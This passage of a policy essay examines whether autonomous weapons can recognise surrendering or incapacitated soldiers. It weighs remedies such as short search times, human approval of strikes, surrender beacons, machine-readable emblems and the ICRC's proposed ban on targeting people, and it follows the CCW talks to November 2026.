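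The wording of the provision on legal reviews appears to have become firmer. In its statement before the adoption, Türkiye listed the paragraph among those that use "must". But it added that each state would conduct reviews only according to its own existing obligations, and that Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I. It also said that the report creates no new legal obligations.

The report's description of an autonomous weapon may also leave a gap. The chair explained that the text distinguishes between a category of targets, within which the system chooses what to attack, and a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have already identified, such as a particular formation. The description covers weapons that choose within a category, but the chair's explanation implies that it may not cover those sent against a specific group. If so, the report's testing provisions might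 not apply to a munition launched at a particular platoon, even though any soldier in the platoon might surrender before the munition arrived.

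## Ways to reduce what the weapon must recognize

If trials cannot show that a weapon reliably recognizes people hors de combat, its users could try to reduce what it must recognize. They could shorten its flight, have a person approve each strike, give soldiers an electronic way to surrender, or keep the weapon away from people. Sparrow considered most of these options in 2015 and concluded that each either leaves some of the problem unsolved or severely limits what armies could do with the weapons.

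### Short flights and long searches

Sparrow says an autonomous weapon is on a "tight leash" if it travels very fast or a short distance and chooses among a few targets that the person launching it can already see. That person can check whether any of them is surrendering, so the weapon does not need to recognize surrender. Someone could still surrender or lose consciousness between launch and impact.

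Sparrow compares this with a homing torpedo that its crew cannot recall. An American Mk 48 torpedo might run for as long as 40 minutes at maximum range, and the target ship could surrender in that time. Sparrow thinks that sinking the ship would then be a tragedy but not a war crime, provided it was a lawful target at launch and had given no sign of surrendering. The torpedo does not seem to be unethical to use just because it cannot detect the surrender.

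The comparison is less reassuring for attacks on infantry. Forty minutes is longer than many searches by loitering munitions, so the torpedo can't be acceptable because its delay is short. It matters more that the crew picked one particular ship and that ships seldom surrender within minutes. An infantry soldier can drop a rifle in a second, and an explosion can incapacitate everyone nearby. In a swarm like the one reported near Bakhmut, where one drone may follow another by seconds, even those seconds may be too long for the second drone to operate without human control.

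Sparrow's example of a long leash is an uncrewed submarine that hunts all military shipping across a wide area. Whoever launches it has little idea which ships will have surrendered by the time it finds them. The risk grows with time, but more and more slowly, because captors eventually take people who have surrendered out of the area. If *r* people become hors de combat each hour and each stays in the area for *T* hours on average, the expected number there *t* hours after launch is *rT*(1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)), assuming there were none at the start. With two people an hour and an average stay of three hours, that is 0.16 people after five minutes, 1.7 after an hour and 5.2 after six hours, levelling off at six. But if troops are afraid to enter an area where autonomous weapons are hunting, nobody collects them and the number keeps rising.

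On one view, a commander may launch such a weapon and accept responsibility for the result as long as the chance of hitting someone who has surrendered is low enough. Sparrow objects that precautions may be owed to each person whose life is at stake, and no human has looked at that person. If launching the weapon counts as attacking every unit that fits its target profile, the risk also grows with the number of units. When each has a 1% chance of having surrendered, the chance that at least one has is 3% for three units and 63% for 100. A user could reply that the weapon launches its own attacks, as a crewed aircraft does, but then no human would be responsible for the individual strikes.

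Mines are the obvious precedent for a weapon that strikes long after anyone last checked the target. The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, and a 1907 convention bans free-floating contact mines that stay dangerous for more than an hour. But anti-tank mines and moored naval mines remain lawful, even though they can't recognize surrender. Sparrow doubts that the comparison with mines settles the matter. He is undecided about such long delays, but his intuition is that it would be wrong to launch a system that might strike months later whether or not its target had surrendered.

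Whether a long search amounts to denial of quarter probably depends less on how long the munition flies than on whether people in the area still have a workable way to surrender. If a munition searches a ridge for half an hour while infantry nearby are accepting prisoners, soldiers on the ridge have some chance to surrender, though they may be killed first. If an army instead kept such weapons over a district for weeks, with no troops there to surrender to and no way to call the weapons off, its conduct would be hard to distinguish from fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors, even if its commanders regretted the result.

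The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS proposed that states limit the duration and area of a weapon's operation and the number of attacks it can make on its own. It also proposed that states ensure the weapon can be deactivated in time or can destroy or disable itself. The draft gave no figures, so even a time limit of three weeks could satisfy it.

### Human approval of each strike

If a person must approve every strike, the weapon is no longer autonomous and only has to find possible targets and send pictures of them. The person then has to recognize surrender or injury through the camera, as drone operators in Ukraine do.

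Designers might want the weapon to ask for approval only in doubtful cases. Sparrow points out that this would not prevent the weapon from misclassifying a surrendering soldier as a lawful target. If the software gave that soldier a high score as a fighter, it would never refer the case to anyone. Four of the five models in the SafeGesture experiment almost never flagged an ambiguous case.

Approving every strike takes time. If a supervisor needs 15 seconds to look properly at each target, and 20 drones reach their targets in the same minute, the army needs five supervisors, or some of the drones have to circle. Speed matters most in defence against missiles, which can't surrender. An army could require approval for strikes on people and leave its missile defences automatic, although the approvals would still slow the army down in a fight between infantry and drones.

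The need for a radio link is harder to avoid. Sparrow counts the ability to work without communications among the main advantages of autonomous weapons. If a weapon holds fire whenever it has no approval, an enemy can disable it by jamming the link. If it attacks unless a supervisor stops it, jamming cuts off the only person who could notice a surrender. The first arrangement protects people hors de combat but gives up the army's ability to attack during jamming, which the second preserves. A requirement for "human supervision" is therefore too vague unless it specifies what the weapon does when the link fails.

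Approval can also become a formality. People tend to trust a machine's suggestions (automation bias), and a supervisor who has approved 50 correct targets may barely look at the next one. Under the December 2025 draft, states should reduce automation bias "as much as possible", but they would not have to set a minimum time for looking at each target. Even careful approval can be out of date by the moment of impact, as with lock-on drones.

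*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the expert group's final report, which describes a system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by its human operator. Because this description is based on what a system can do, a drone that could attack without approval might count as autonomous even if its users never let it do so.

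### Surrender beacons

Sparrow also discusses a "surrender beacon", an electronic device that broadcasts an internationally agreed signal on an agreed frequency. The signal would have only one meaning, and a receiver could detect it through smoke and darkness. The weapon would no longer have to interpret an unfamiliar gesture from anyone with a working beacon.

Aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles could plausibly carry surrender beacons, which would also help their crews surrender to people. Sparrow doubts that every infantry unit in the world could have one, let alone every soldier, and finds it "wildly implausible" that militias and insurgents could equip their members.

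If the beacon is only an additional sign of surrender, the weapon must still recognize raised hands, white flags and other signs, though fewer people would depend on its doing so. If the beacon is the only sign that counts, recognition becomes easy, but soldiers without a working beacon, because they have lost it or its battery is flat, can't surrender to the weapon. Sparrow says this would be disastrous for them but finds it debatable whether the policy would be unacceptable, since no policy can ensure that every attempt to surrender succeeds.

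Sparrow may be too generous here. Missing a signal in the fog is different from deciding beforehand to ignore every signal but one. Article 41 doesn't limit the means of surrender, and a rule that recognized only beacons as surrender would deny its protection to the fighters least likely to have one.

Beacons would do even less for incapacitated soldiers, because an unconscious person cannot switch one on. A device could activate automatically when it detected an abnormal pulse or a long period without movement, but, like a remote sensor, it could not easily distinguish injury from sleep, fear or an ambush. The signal could also endanger the sender because it would reveal the soldier's position to both sides, a serious risk if the soldier's own army shoots people who surrender.

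### An emblem that machines can read

A red cross painted on a roof is no use to a weapon that navigates by radar. The cross-frequency emblem that Hinck and colleagues propose would add signals that other sensors can detect. For a hospital or another fixed site, it would work as follows:

1. The site broadcasts a radar signal that marks it as protected.
2. The weapon receives the signal and works out where it came from, using GPS to determine its own position.
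3. It checks a database to see whether that location belongs to a protected site.
4. If so, it sends a radio query, and an electronic tag at the site replies. The tag uses RFID, the technology in many access cards.
5. The weapon stops its attack and leaves the protected area.

Combining the signals makes deception harder. An army that put a transmitter on an ammunition dump would also have to get the dump's location into the database. But the weapon needs a data link to check the database, so jamming is a problem here too. Hinck and colleagues suggest that a human could decide unclear cases. A machine-readable emblem also helps only if the attacker programs the weapon to respect it. Hinck and colleagues cite attacks on designated facilities at Kunduz in Afghanistan in 2015 and al-Atareb in Syria in 2021, both of which happened despite protected zones based on shared GPS data.

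Wounded and surrendering soldiers can't carry radar transmitters, so Hinck and colleagues suggest putting an RFID tag on every hand-held weapon instead. An autonomous weapon would treat anyone without a tagged weapon as protected. This default is attractive because civilians and soldiers who have left their rifles behind would need no equipment. But a soldier who surrendered with a slung rifle, as coalition leaflets instructed in 1991, would still be classified as armed, and so would an unconscious soldier lying on a rifle. A fighter who removed the tag from his weapon would be classified as protected.

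Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that all manufacturers would have to take part and that every existing hand-held weapon would need a tag. Reading the tags would also be difficult. Tags with their own power source can have a range of several kilometres, but walls and other radio signals can block them, and tags that reply at the same time can interfere with each other. If an autonomous weapon failed to read a tag, it would spare an armed soldier, which is at least the safer error for people hors de combat. The larger obstacle is probably that few armies would accept tags that could help an enemy locate their soldiers.

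Beacons and emblems both need protection against forgery. Hinck and colleagues mention encryption and authentication, which here means checking which device sent a signal. A fixed code would not be enough, because an enemy could record and replay it. In a standard solution, the weapon sends a new random number each time. The beacon uses a secret key to produce a digital signature for that number, and the weapon checks the signature with the matching public key. An old recording fails because its signature is for a different number. An enemy could still relay the query to a real beacon somewhere else, so the weapon would also need to check where the reply came from.

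Authentication shows that the beacon is genuine, but not that its user intends to stop fighting. Soldiers could feign surrender with a real beacon as easily as with raised hands. Strict checks could also make the weapon miss a real surrender, for example if a shell fragment damaged a beacon so that its signature no longer verified. Strict checks make sense for a site's emblem, because a false one could shelter an ammunition dump for years. With surrender, it would be safer for the weapon to hold fire on an unverified signal and keep watching, if it can.

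### Recognizing at least the plainest signs

Scholz, Galliott and colleagues propose that weapons should at least recognize unambiguous protected signs, such as a red cross or a standard gesture of surrender, and abort the attack when they detect one. They call this more modest requirement "minimally just" autonomy. The software would not have to judge whether an attack was lawful overall. It could only stop a strike that would otherwise go ahead, so it could also be useful on guided missiles and lock-on drones.

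Suppose such weapons are about to hit 100 people hors de combat, of whom 40 are showing standard signs of surrender. If the software recognizes 90% of those signs, it saves 36 people. The weapons still attack the other 64, most of whom are wounded or signalling in nonstandard ways.

Whether that is good enough depends on what the army would have done without the software. If it would have fired the same missiles anyway, the check saves 36 people with few drawbacks. But if the army now considers its drones safe enough to replace infantry, the 64% miss rate could be much worse than that of the soldiers they replace. The proposal is therefore convincing as an improvement to existing weapons, but not as a sufficient condition for using new ones against people. Wood's call for minimal means of recognition doesn't settle this question either.

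### Attacking weapons instead of people

John Canning, who was influential in the early American debate, argued for limiting what autonomous weapons may attack. Sparrow discusses three versions of this idea: attacking only uncrewed machines, only forces that are firing, or only the enemy's weapons.

A weapon that attacks only uncrewed machines does not need to recognize surrender, provided it can tell that nobody is inside. This may be difficult with a tank that can operate with or without a crew. Sparrow thought in 2015 that such a limit would leave armies little reason to develop autonomous weapons. That objection is weaker now that drones and ground robots are common at the front in Ukraine, since a weapon limited to attacking them would have many targets.

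Limiting attacks to people who are firing also removes much of the problem, because someone who is firing has clearly not surrendered. Enemy troops could avoid attack by holding fire, but Sparrow notes that a machine that silenced enemy guns just by circling overhead would still be useful. A weapon limited in this way could not attack troops moving into position. It would also need to detect whether its target had stopped firing before impact, and to avoid hitting a wounded soldier lying beside the gun.

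Attacking only the enemy's weapons reduces the danger to people without making surrender easier to recognize. Canning imagined machines that could destroy a rifle with a diamond-tipped saw. Sparrow doubts that this is practical and points out that almost anything powerful enough to disable a weapon can kill someone. An attack on a tank's gun may kill the crew, and an attack on a naval gun may put a hole in the ship. Weapons sold as non-lethal have similar risks, since rubber bullets can hit an eye socket and gas can suffocate people with asthma. People who have surrendered also have a right not to be attacked with these weapons.

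### Keeping to the sea and air

Sparrow thinks the most promising approach is to confine autonomous weapons to kinds of combat in which surrender is rare or easy to recognize. Recognizing surrender is hardly an issue in air-to-air combat, which has no agreed signal for it. Warships signal with flags and lights, which machines could already interpret reasonably well in 2015. Sparrow thought machines might also recognize a submarine's surrender, whether it surfaced or used an underwater telephone.

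The American CAPTOR mine released its torpedo only at enemy submarines under water, so it was very unlikely to attack one that had surfaced to surrender. It could stay in place for a long time without much risk to people hors de combat, whereas a drone searching a trench for five minutes might encounter several such people.

A weapon restricted to ships and aircraft must still avoid attacking people who have left them, but a lifeboat, a swimmer or someone descending by parachute looks very different from a warship or a jet, so the software has a much easier task. Tanks are harder, because a weapon that recognized the tank but not the crew surrendering on its roof would kill them. Restricting weapons to these targets also doesn't help armies that want autonomous weapons mainly to fight infantry in towns and trenches, where recognition is hardest.

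### The proposed ban on targeting people

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC proposed treaty wording that would remove most of the recognition problem. The treaty would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile otherwise represents people. This would cover both weapons designed to target people and weapons used that way, so an army could not avoid the ban by loading a human target profile into a general-purpose drone.

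The ICRC would also restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. These keep their military status, unlike a civilian bus that carries troops for a day and then returns to ordinary service.

Under the two provisions together, the weapon would not need to tell a surrendering infantry soldier from a fighting one, because it could attack neither. Crews inside tanks and ships would still be at risk, as would anyone near the target. The wording also leaves some cases unclear, such as whether a target profile for rifles, as in Canning's scheme, "represents" the people carrying them. It probably should count as doing so, since the weapon would in practice be searching for armed people.

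The ICRC has other reasons for the ban, which would apply even if a machine recognized surrender perfectly. It is concerned that police and other security forces might acquire anti-personnel autonomous weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary. It also warns that armed groups could modify or misuse the weapons.

### The case against new prohibitions

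Russia opposes new restrictions because it holds that existing humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons. Türkiye told the expert group that the group's work should not be a step toward a binding instrument, according to a United Nations transcript. It also said that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data. Without that code and data, outsiders would find it hard to check whether a recognizer had been trained on enough examples of surrendering or wounded soldiers.

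The best argument against new rules is that Article 41 already forbids attacks on people hors de combat, whatever the weapon. A treaty that repeated this duty would add little, and a ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons might prevent armies from using machines that, if Heller is right, will eventually follow the law better than soldiers do.

But existing law does not settle how many foreseeable misses are acceptable, and the ICRC's ban would make that question much less important. The potential loss is also speculative for now, given the lack of public tests of surrender recognition. If good evidence appeared, the humanitarian loss from a ban would be harder to dismiss, and states would have reason to reconsider its breadth.

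Some states that favour consensus do not oppose new rules. At the September preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, China supported the continuous development of rules within the convention, and the United Kingdom wanted a way forward with broad support. Austria argued that another discussion-only mandate would resolve nothing and called for negotiations on a protocol.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

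Treaty supporters entered the conference with a weakened but usable text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the expert group's September report left out some of the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. In November, most states taking part initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold, who supports a treaty. Midway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in support in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

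The convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Løvold reports that the United States and Russia gradually weakened the proposal over the week. At about 2:00 on Saturday 21 November, the text on the screen still included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions".

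States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open, so any one of them can still block a binding protocol. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December, called for revisiting a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

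The November decision, as Løvold describes it, contains no rule on people hors de combat. The expert group's texts also seem to have offered them little specific protection. The December 2025 draft expressly prohibited attacks on civilians but covered people hors de combat only through its general requirement to follow humanitarian law, without mentioning them. It also said that states should restrict the weapons to "military objects", which would have protected surrendering infantry indirectly. In August, however, the ICRC found that the July draft had dropped the restriction to military objectives and contained no ban on targeting people. The chair's summary of the adopted report mentions human judgement and control, risk reduction, and accountability, but no separate rule on surrender or incapacity.
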